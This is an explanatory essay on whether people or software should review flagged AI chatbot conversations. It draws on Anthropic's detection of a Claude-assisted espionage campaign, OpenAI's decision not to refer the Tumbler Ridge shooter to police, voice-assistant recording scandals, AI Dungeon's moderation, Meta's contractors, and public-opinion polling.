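In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The investigation combined automated and human work.

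Software detected the campaign first. That December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the company had several detection systems. They included cyber classifiers and YARA rules, patterns that security teams use to recognise malicious software. One of these systems "triggered an immediate human investigation" within two weeks of the first attack activity that Anthropic could confirm.

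| Step | How Anthropic did it |
|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious activity | An automated system raised the alarm |
| Working out the extent of the campaign | Investigators, with Claude analysing much of the data |
| Identifying who was responsible | Anthropic's investigation, using technical evidence, the choice of targets and the attackers' working hours |
| Banning accounts | Over ten days, as the investigation identified them |
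| Warning victims and contacting authorities | During the same ten days |
| Preventing a repeat | Anthropic improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection |

The investigation was necessary because the individual tasks looked legitimate. A request to scan a network for weaknesses can come from the network's own security team. The purpose became clear only when investigators connected activity across accounts. They also had to decide who was behind it. The operators took lunch breaks on Chinese time and stopped work on Chinese public holidays, which is evidence that a misuse classifier would not be designed to look for.

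Claude helped investigators extensively with the analysis because the campaign produced far too much data for people to read. Anthropic has not tested whether Claude could have reached the same conclusions alone, and its report does not include the number of false alarms investigators handled in the same period. The case therefore cannot be used to calculate the detection system's precision or to measure how much better the human investigators were than software.

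It does show that automatic detection came late for some victims, taking up to two weeks, when the attackers could make several requests per second. Attacks of this type have since become more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working. In one case, a criminal went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

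A ten-day investigation cannot stop an attack that takes three hours. To prevent the damage, a provider needs software that blocks the request or suspends the account before a person reviews the case, and it must accept that the software will sometimes cut off a legitimate security team. People can then establish what happened, restore access if the software was wrong, and decide whom to warn.

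## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision not to call the police

Deciding whom to warn can be the hardest part of monitoring. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Both sides in the dispute over human review can cite this case, because software found the account and people decided what to do about it.

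### From the flag to the lawsuits

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer the case to the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

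The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) had already reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do after Van Rootselaar described, over several days, scenarios involving gun violence. Some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

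Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town's residents in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities.

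Victims' families have sued OpenAI. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* describes an early claim on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker severely injured. More families sued in April. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. The B.C. government filed its own suit on 21 September.

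### Where the accounts differ

| Question | OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal | Victims' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious were the conversations? | They broke the rules but showed no credible and imminent planning | They alarmed employees, some of whom saw a sign of possible real violence | They posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| What did staff recommend? | The review found no grounds for a referral | Some staff wanted to call the police | The investigations team recommended calling the police |
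| Who decided? | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs | Company leaders | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |

The middle column is based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, although OpenAI told the newspaper that it had considered alerting the police. The right-hand column is the least certain. At least one complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

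Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that political or public relations concerns played no role. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. In the quoted denial, he did not say whether investigators had recommended a referral.

The province's suit does little to settle the matter. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on whistleblowers and on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, so the parts that repeat the newspaper are not independent confirmation. The province wants damages, including the cost of a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The legal newsletter post *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (kylaleelawyer, 2026) describes the theory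 behind the case as new and the obstacles as real.

Some press reports, including Fortune's, say that OpenAI employees flagged the account. O'Leary and The Wall Street Journal both say that software flagged it, and neither suggests that a person would have found these conversations without an automated flag.

The shooter's chat logs should soon provide better evidence. OpenAI fought to keep them secret, but on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court is due to publish them on 8 December, without the parts about weapons and explosives. Readers will then be able to judge how alarming the conversations were, but unlike the reviewers, they will know that a shooting followed. A fairer test would mix these logs with those of other users who were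 banned for violent content but never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who don't recognise the case to pick out the dangerous users.

### What counted as an imminent threat

OpenAI publicly described its referral policy in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August 2025, two months after the ban. When the company detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that was trained on its usage policies and could ban accounts. If the team found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement".

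OpenAI's spokeswoman described nearly the same test to The Wall Street Journal when explaining the June decision, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's letter refers to credible and imminent *planning*, which is narrower, because someone who describes shootings for several days may be a risk to others without having written down a plan. OpenAI has not published the instructions its reviewers used that June, so it is unclear which version they applied.

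Under any of these wordings, "imminent" would have been hard to establish, because almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A reviewer in June could have applied the rule correctly, concluded that violence was not about to happen, and so decided not to report a person who later killed people.

The reviewers also had incomplete information. Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The police did not know about the conversations, and OpenAI, as far as anyone has shown, did not know about the guns. This is a good reason to set the threshold for a referral below the level of proof needed for an arrest, since the police can check a worrying report against records that the company will never see.

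A referral would not necessarily have stopped the attack. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call to the RCMP, Canada's national police force, might have led officers to look again at access to guns. But officers had already intervened in this household, and nobody can say what they would have done with one more warning eight months before the attack.

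### What OpenAI and Canada did next

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria for referring accounts to the police "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The revised criteria do not require a stated target, means and time, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under them.

Global News asked OpenAI exactly when this change took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old ones, including Van Rootselaar's. About a week after the letter, The Logic reported that Altman had told Solomon that reassessments were already under way, possibly of such accounts.

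The letter also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag possible violence. In August 2025 OpenAI had said that it "may" refer a case involving an imminent threat, but its April 2026 statement dropped that qualification.

In October OpenAI announced more automation. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog's summary of the announcement. These steps are sensible to automate because a user can recover from a wrongly ended chat much more easily than from a wrongful visit by the police.

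OpenAI also disclosed that it had made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most roughly one referral per million users. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI gave no referral figure for any earlier quarter and did not break the total down by outcome, so it is unclear whether the looser criteria led to more referrals or whether the referrals were useful. The company plans to publish its first report on community safety in early 2027.

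Canada's response was largely demands, investigations and lawsuits. Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* reports that Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not make them quickly. It adds that two earlier attempts to pass an online harms law had failed. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess OpenAI's new protocols. The B.C. government (2026) called for national standards for all AI companies, with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns.

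British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation and ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

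### Why nobody called

Many critics believe that human reviewers saw the danger and their superiors overruled them. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) gives this account, and the victims' lawyers base their case on it. If it is right, the reviewers understood something in the conversations that a score could not convey, as defenders of human review expect, and the company should have let them act on it.

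The public evidence for this is thinner than the lawsuits suggest. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of about a dozen employees wanted to call the police, but not how many, or whether they included those with the most relevant training. Disagreement is normal in this kind of work, as Alipour and colleagues found among Reddit's moderators. To know whether the employees who wanted a referral had better judgement than their leaders, we would need to see the other cases they wanted to refer. If they had urged a referral in 50 cases that year and 49 of the users turned out to be harmless, their judgement here would look less remarkable, although the company might still have been wrong to ignore it.

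A different explanation is that the staff and leaders followed a bad rule. OpenAI has nearly conceded this by loosening its criteria and stating that the same account would now lead to a referral. This explanation requires no assumptions about who overruled whom, and it fits the eight-month gap between the ban and the attack. But a company that rewrites a rule after a tragedy will make sure the new rule covers that tragedy, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how well the new criteria work on future cases.

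Others argue that detection worked and blame a lack of accountability. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, contrasts OpenAI's voluntary promises with enforceable legal duties. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except those who profit from the product. In a statement on the September complaints, Sharma (2026) said OpenAI's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected.

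OpenAI's software detected the first account but missed the second, on which the conversations continued, possibly until the attack. A referral in June would have mattered less if the company had noticed the user's return and let reviewers decide again whether to call the police.

The complaint about accountability is stronger. Defenders of human review want an identifiable decision-maker, but the victims and the company still disagree in court about who made this decision, almost a year and a half later. Human involvement alone did not make anyone answerable. OpenAI could have recorded who decided and why, and shown that record to an outside authority. According to CIPPIC, one idea raised in the talks with Canadian officials was to have Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told.

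The three explanations are compatible. Some employees may have urged a call to the police, and their leaders may have refused by applying too strict a threshold, with no outsider able to question either group. The threshold is the best-supported fault so far, because OpenAI has changed it. Replacing the reviewers with software would not have corrected that fault, since a program applying the same test of imminence might well have reached the same answer more quickly.

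### The cost of more referrals

Lowering the threshold means sending the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a service flags 10,000 users a year for violent conversations, and 10 of them will go on to attack somebody. Under a strict threshold, reviewers refer 4 of the 10 and about 100 of the other users. Under a looser one, they refer 8 of the 10 and about 500 of the others.

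| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Other users referred, out of 9,990 | about 100 | about 500 |
| Share of referrals that concern a future attacker | about 4% | about 1.6% |

The looser threshold finds four more attackers but also leads to about 400 more referrals of other people, or 100 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept this if an officer only checked some records and perhaps made a phone call after each referral, but far fewer would if armed officers went to the home of a teenager who had been writing a horror story. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families.

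Users objected even to the stricter policy. When OpenAI mentioned police referrals in August 2025, Al-Sibai reported an angry reaction to the news that the company was scanning conversations. *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* (Apostol, 2025) described critics' fears that monitoring would spread to other purposes and that people who knew about it would speak less openly. Critics also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained its reviewers or how reviewers decided which cases to escalate.

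The worry that people will be less open with chatbots concerns safety as well as privacy. A person with violent thoughts who stops confiding in a chatbot no longer gets its suggestions to seek help, and the company has nothing to detect. No one has measured how often this happens.

A legal duty to report could make the problem worse if it punished companies only for the attackers they missed. A company facing that penalty would refer almost every doubtful case and have a reason to read more conversations to find them. A better law would also require companies to publish how many referrals they make and what came of them, so that regulators could see the harm from false alarms. The police would have to supply the outcomes, since OpenAI cannot know what officers found.

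### The Raine complaint

Reviewers considered Van Rootselaar's conversations and decided not to refer them to the police. In a complaint filed against OpenAI in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, allege a more basic failure: the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and nobody intervened.

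*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations. In its November 2025 court answer, the company argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

If the figures in the complaint are right, the software gave a score above 90%, a strong signal of danger, but no effective action followed. OpenAI had acknowledged the opposite problem in August 2025, when it said that harmful content sometimes got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

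OpenAI's policy at the time helps explain how this could happen. The review team it described handled threats to other people. For users at risk of harming themselves, the company relied on ChatGPT's training to respond with empathy and point to crisis lines, and on classifiers that blocked some replies. It admitted that these safeguards could weaken in very long conversations. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

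The case for human review is unusually good here. A single flag for self-harm is weak evidence, because a student may be discussing a novel or worrying about a friend. Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence, even though they could all come from one long piece of fiction. A provider that groups flags by account can check that with one review instead of 377. Such a review intrudes on privacy, since these are among the most intimate conversations people have with a chatbot, but it affects far fewer users than if staff read every flagged message.

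After reading such an account, OpenAI would still have to decide whom to tell. The police are often a poor choice when someone is in despair, and the company has since added other options. Its parental controls, introduced in autumn 2025, let it notify a parent when software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar feature for adults. They can nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm.

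These alerts disclose less than a police referral and go to people who may already know the user well. But they work only if someone has set them up in advance. An adult who has nominated nobody, or a teenager whose parents have not linked their accounts, has no more protection from them than Raine had.

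## Contractors who heard voice recordings and read private chats

Critics blamed OpenAI for what its staff did after reading a user's conversations. In other cases, the scandal was that people were reading or listening at all. Most of these reviewers were grading voice assistants or labelling data to train AI, not looking for misuse, and many worked for outside contractors. Users usually learned about the reviewers afterwards, from a journalist.

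### Voice assistants in 2019

On 10 April 2019, Bloomberg revealed that thousands of people listened to recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers. Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* explains that contractors and employees, from Boston to Romania, transcribed and annotated the recordings to help Alexa, the speakers' assistant, understand speech better. According to Futurism, workers sometimes shared clips in internal chat rooms because the clips were funny or to relieve stress after hearing something disturbing. Two workers heard what sounded like a sexual assault. They said they asked how to handle such cases and were told that it "wasn't Amazon's job to interfere". Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings.

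In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS listened to more than a thousand recordings from Google's assistant. SiliconANGLE's *Privacy fail* (2019) reported that a Google partner in the Netherlands had leaked them. In 153 of the recordings, nobody had said the phrase that is supposed to start a recording.

Later that month, a contractor told the Guardian about similar work on Apple's assistant, Siri. In what Apple called grading, workers checked whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether Siri had recognised the request correctly, and whether it had responded appropriately. The contractor said they regularly heard drug deals, medical details and people having sex. IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings* summarises a more mundane account from another former contractor, who said workers had to grade more than 1,000 recordings a shift, most of them ordinary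 commands a few seconds long, and only occasionally heard personal information. Both accounts can be true, because if one recording in 500 was sensitive, each worker would have heard about two a shift.

Apple first said that workers heard fewer than 1% of recordings, and later put the figure at less than 0.2% of requests. If Apple chose requests at random, someone who made ten a day could have had up to seven graded in a year, with no way of knowing. As MIT Technology Review noted, Apple did not explicitly disclose the practice in its consumer terms, and the only way to opt out was to stop using Siri.

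Apple also said the recordings were not linked to users' Apple IDs. But the contractor, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), said the recordings came with location, contact details and app data. Removing an Apple ID does not make a recording anonymous, since a doctor discussing a patient may say the patient's name.

Apple suspended grading in early August and apologised on the 28th. Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) announced that the company would stop keeping audio by default. Only Apple employees would listen to audio samples from users who opted in, and they would work to delete anything Siri had recorded by accident. Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts of requests without asking users to opt in.

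American Siri users had already sued. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million in the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024). It also agreed to confirm that it had deleted individual recordings from before October 2019, and to publish a page explaining the opt-in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in September 2025, and claimants received about $8 per device, according to CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?*

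The settlement does little to clarify whether companies may have people listen to recordings. To claim a payment, users had to swear that Siri had activated unintentionally during a private conversation, but they did not have to show that anyone had heard it. The suit also alleged that other businesses had used the conversations to target advertising.

### Why misuse review cannot be opt-in

Apple could make review voluntary because it was measuring how well Siri worked, and recordings from volunteers are good enough for that. A provider looking for fraud or planned violence cannot rely on volunteers, because the people it most needs to find would decline. It can more easily adopt Apple's other changes by telling users that people may read their conversations, having its own employees do the review, and deleting material that reviewers should never have received.

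Misuse review may also expose more innocent users than Siri grading did, depending largely on its automated filters. Apple's workers graded at most 0.2% of Siri requests. In the invented AI service from earlier, one classifier sends 1% of harmless exchanges to reviewers, at least five times Apple's share. With two good automated stages, reviewers see about 0.01% of harmless exchanges, a twentieth of Apple's upper figure.

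Many people in the leaked Google recordings did not know that a device was listening, whereas chatbot users choose to type. But a flagged conversation may run for pages, and a classifier selects it because it mentions violence, sex or crime. Reviewers of flagged chats will therefore see a larger share of sensitive material than people who grade randomly selected voice commands, such as requests to set a timer.

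When Amazon's workers heard a possible assault, the company had to decide whether to act, a problem that also arises in misuse review. If a company has no good procedure for making that decision, the people in the recording lose their privacy without gaining any protection.

### AI Dungeon and its filter

The 2021 dispute over AI Dungeon is a closer comparison, because the game's staff were looking for misuse. AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from Latitude, a startup in Utah. The player types an action, and a language model (OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time) writes what happens next. Many players used the game for private erotic fiction, and two told Vice that they found it therapeutic (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*).

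That April, a new OpenAI monitoring system found that some players were generating sexual stories about children, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters* that it had to choose between OpenAI's filters, which it considered too strict for an adventure game, and building its own in a hurry.

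Latitude began testing its own filter on 26 April without telling players. Utah Business reported that the filter was meant to catch sexual content involving minors, but that a mention of an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. One player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle was flagged just after a swear word. The same player's story about a mother could not continue when she hugged her children goodbye. Players also posted examples of stories the filter should have caught but didn't.

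The flags mattered more because people could read the flagged stories, including private ones. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, said that a company developer reviewed cases to check the automated system's accuracy. The reviewer would stop reading if a flag appeared to be wrong, but "may look at the user's other stories" if it appeared to be right. A poor filter therefore interrupted innocent players' stories and gave a stranger a reason to read them.

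Human checks did not prevent wrongful bans either. The first version banned some players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of those bans were mistakes. It was also hard to tell who was responsible for a story, since the player and the model wrote it together. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude says it then found such material in OpenAI's original model too. As a result, some players lost their accounts over passages the AI had written.

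The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Many players' complaints were about people reading private fiction, which one player compared to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". But players were also angry about other things, including the censorship, the false alarms and a security flaw, so the rating does not measure how much they minded human readers.

### A leak from the work of training a filter

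In May 2021, someone posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at Taskup, a company used by a data-labelling vendor that OpenAI had hired. The contractor labelled text so that OpenAI could detect sexual content involving children. The text included AI Dungeon stories, which Latitude says OpenAI had shared without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

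The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. No such information became public, but Latitude thought the player might have typed real names and places into a story. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor.

This leak is the most direct evidence here of a privacy risk in misuse detection. It also complicates the case for automation, because a classifier that examines chats without human readers may have learned from examples that people read and labelled. Anthropic reduced the need for such labelling by generating training examples for its weapons classifiers. A company that trains classifiers on real conversations should count the people who label them when it compares the privacy risks of software and human review.

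The security flaw was a separate incident, although players often confused the two. According to Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability*, an outsider accessed its systems for several days in April before reporting the problem. Having no reviewers would not have prevented that breach, because the stories would still have been on the company's servers.

### What Latitude changed

Latitude ended human moderation of private stories in August 2021. That month it also agreed with OpenAI to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* notes that those models were slower.

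Latitude has since changed its primary AI provider and now restricts the AI instead of policing players. Its *How does content moderation work?* describes a system that generates several possible replies and delivers one that passes the filter. If none passes, the player sees an explanation. Nobody reviews the blocked attempt, and the player faces no penalty, however often this happens. Staff read private text only with the player's permission, such as when a player asks for support.

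This works for AI Dungeon because Latitude wants to prevent the text itself, so blocking it is enough. It would not work for a chatbot whose user is planning an attack, because the user can keep planning after the chatbot refuses. Latitude says players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but it gives no figures for how much forbidden content still gets through. In its account of 2021, Latitude is also explaining its own failure. It says OpenAI required the human moderation, and it blames former employees and consultants for some of the decisions.

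### Meta's chatbot and glasses

Contractors were still reading private conversations in 2025. In August, four of them told Business Insider that they had reviewed chats with Meta's AI assistant. They had worked through Outlier and Alignerr, two companies that supply people to train AI (Smith, 2025). They saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and said that Meta's projects contained unredacted personal data more often than similar projects for other Silicon Valley clients. Two had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

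Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see. A spokesperson added that contractors on projects to personalise the AI could access certain personal information under the company's public privacy policy and AI terms (Fortune China, 2025). In Meta's view, these documents gave users notice, but a clause in the terms is weak notice if someone typing a phone number into a chat doesn't know that a contractor may read it.

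On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were viewing footage from Meta's smart glasses. The workers labelled data for Sama, a Meta contractor, to help train the AI in the glasses. They described seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex, and some footage showed bank details.

Accounts differ on how much choice wearers had. Fortune (2026) said the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder pointed out that the AI assistant automatically processes speech, images and sometimes video, that wearers cannot turn this processing off, and that Meta's terms allow the company to share the data with third parties. Meta had advertised the glasses as built "with your privacy in mind". Meta said that people might review interactions with the AI, but Kanchwala (2026) noted that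 the company did not directly address the intimate footage.

A lawsuit challenges Meta's privacy claims. By September 2026, according to Fortune, the amended complaint also covered bystanders, who never agreed to any terms. Chatbots also receive information about people who haven't agreed to their terms, though on a smaller scale, because users paste in messages from friends and describe their partners' illnesses.

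| Material | Purpose of human access | What the company had told users | Who read, watched or listened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri recordings, 2019 | Quality control | Nothing explicit in the consumer terms | Contractors |
| AI Dungeon stories, 2021 | Finding misuse and improving the filter | Nothing before the filter test began | Latitude staff |
| AI Dungeon samples, 2021 | Training software to detect misuse | Latitude did not know, so it could not tell players | A contractor at Taskup |
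| Meta AI chats, 2025 | Improving the AI | Its public terms allowed some access, Meta says | Contractors from Outlier and Alignerr |
| Meta glasses footage, 2026 | Training the AI | Advertisements stressed privacy, while the terms allowed sharing | Sama workers in Nairobi |

It is unclear whether any of these companies logged which worker opened which item. OpenAI traced the 4chan leak to one Taskup contractor, but only after the excerpts were public.

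### Control that users can see

The workers in most of these cases had access to private material but no power to help the user. A Siri grader could not reverse a decision about the person in the recording, and that person could not ask the grader for help or even learn that someone had listened. Most of these cases therefore lacked the visible human control that defenders of human review say people trust.

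AI Dungeon now offers a small example of visible control. Software gives an age rating to each scenario a player wants to publish, and a player who disagrees with the rating can ask a person to check it. The player knows that someone will read the text, wants them to, and can see the result. Appeals by users who have been banned from a chatbot could work the same way. The first human review of a flag is harder to make visible because the user hasn't asked for it and usually doesn't know about it.

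So far, outsiders have learned about much of this access from workers willing to talk, which is an unreliable safeguard. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish investigation. The timing does not prove that Meta was punishing anyone, but workers at other contractors may well decide it is safer to keep quiet.

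Access controls such as Microsoft's, which require a manager's approval, make snooping harder but give customers no way to know whether anyone has looked. A provider could notify users after a person has read their conversation and found nothing wrong. Notifying only these users would avoid warning most people under investigation, though it would also reassure any offender the reviewer had wrongly cleared. The company would have to send a notice for every false flag that a person read, which would give it a strong reason to improve its filters.

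## Public trust in human and automated reviewers

The voice-assistant scandals of 2019 began when users learned that people had been listening to them. Defenders of human review nevertheless argue that it makes monitoring more trustworthy, as long as users know who is in charge and what that person can do.

On this view, users want bans and police referrals to be decided by someone who can understand what they meant, take responsibility for mistakes and correct them. Software can examine messages and even reverse its own decisions, but nobody can hold it responsible. Users who see no person in charge will therefore not trust the system, however accurate it is.

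Reviewers can reassure only the people who know about them. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes the related point that social media users who don't know a platform has penalised them cannot spot a mistake or try to get it corrected.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that "people do not use technology they do not trust" and that earning trust "requires keeping humans at the center" of how the company designs and deploys AI. The foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives more emphasis to governance, described as "disciplined action, continuous improvement, and openness about our progress and priorities". Neither statement requires a person to read customers' prompts, and both are compatible with Azure's practice of having a language model review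 flags first.

AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes an American coalition that includes the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. "Keeping humans in charge" is one of the five themes of its declaration. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), though his concern was AI that could improve itself. A person could support human control over AI and still object to human reviewers reading their chats.

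### What people tell pollsters about oversight

Opinion polls find plenty of support for human control of AI. A February 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 80% of 1,004 likely US voters supported keeping humans in charge of AI, with strong oversight and clear limits (cited on the website HumanXAI, 2026). Few people would oppose that combination, and it doesn't specify whether the humans in charge would read individual conversations or supervise the software that reads them.

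British surveys are more careful but mostly concern rules and institutions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* dates the fieldwork to November 2024 and describes the panel as probability-based, which makes the survey more reliable than a poll of volunteers. An automated monitor under a strict regulator could satisfy these respondents as well as a human reviewer.

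Human oversight seems to matter to people in Britain. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that earlier surveys linked comfort with AI to safeguards such as data security, explanations of decisions and human oversight. In ADR UK's *What do people really think about AI?*, two Ada Lovelace Institute researchers add that attitudes often depend on the situation, the expected benefits and whether people feel the oversight is meaningful. Somebody who wants a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis may feel differently about an employee checking a private chat.

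People also distinguish outside oversight of a company from the company's oversight of itself. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes later Ada Lovelace polling in which the British public was not very comfortable with private companies setting standards alone. People wanted an authority that could step in when a system caused harm or treated someone unfairly. A provider's own reviewers don't meet that demand because they work for the company and apply its rules.

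Canadian pollsters, prompted by the Tumbler Ridge shooting, have come closest to asking about the monitoring of chatbots. In March, the Angus Reid Institute (2026) asked whether companies like OpenAI should have to report users' activity to the authorities. Of those surveyed, 32% favoured a duty to report "potentially illegal" activity and 45% a duty to report only illegal activity, which together makes 77% in favour of some legal duty. Describing a shooting to a chatbot is not necessarily a crime, so the more popular option might not have covered the conversations that led to the debate.

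Canadians also worry about privacy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 79% of a nationally representative sample of 1,454 people were concerned about chatbots violating privacy. If both surveys describe the population accurately, at least 56% of Canadians both want mandatory reporting and worry about privacy. The Logic (2026), a Canadian news outlet, found this overlap directly among its subscribers, who are not a representative sample. In April, 77% of them supported making chatbot companies report suspected imminent violence, and nearly all had reservations about trusting those companies with their privacy.

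None of these figures measures consent to human review. Someone who wants dangerous users reported may assume that software will find them, or that staff will read only other people's chats. Pollsters could learn more by asking about the choice a provider faces: if software flags one of your conversations, should an employee read it before the company acts, or should software decide and make more mistakes? They would also have to specify how many more, because the answer could easily depend on it.

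### Does it matter who moderates?

Several experiments have varied who supposedly made a moderation decision. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) did this with 93 American Facebook users and nine real posts that people disagreed about, involving incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. Each participant saw four of the posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users.

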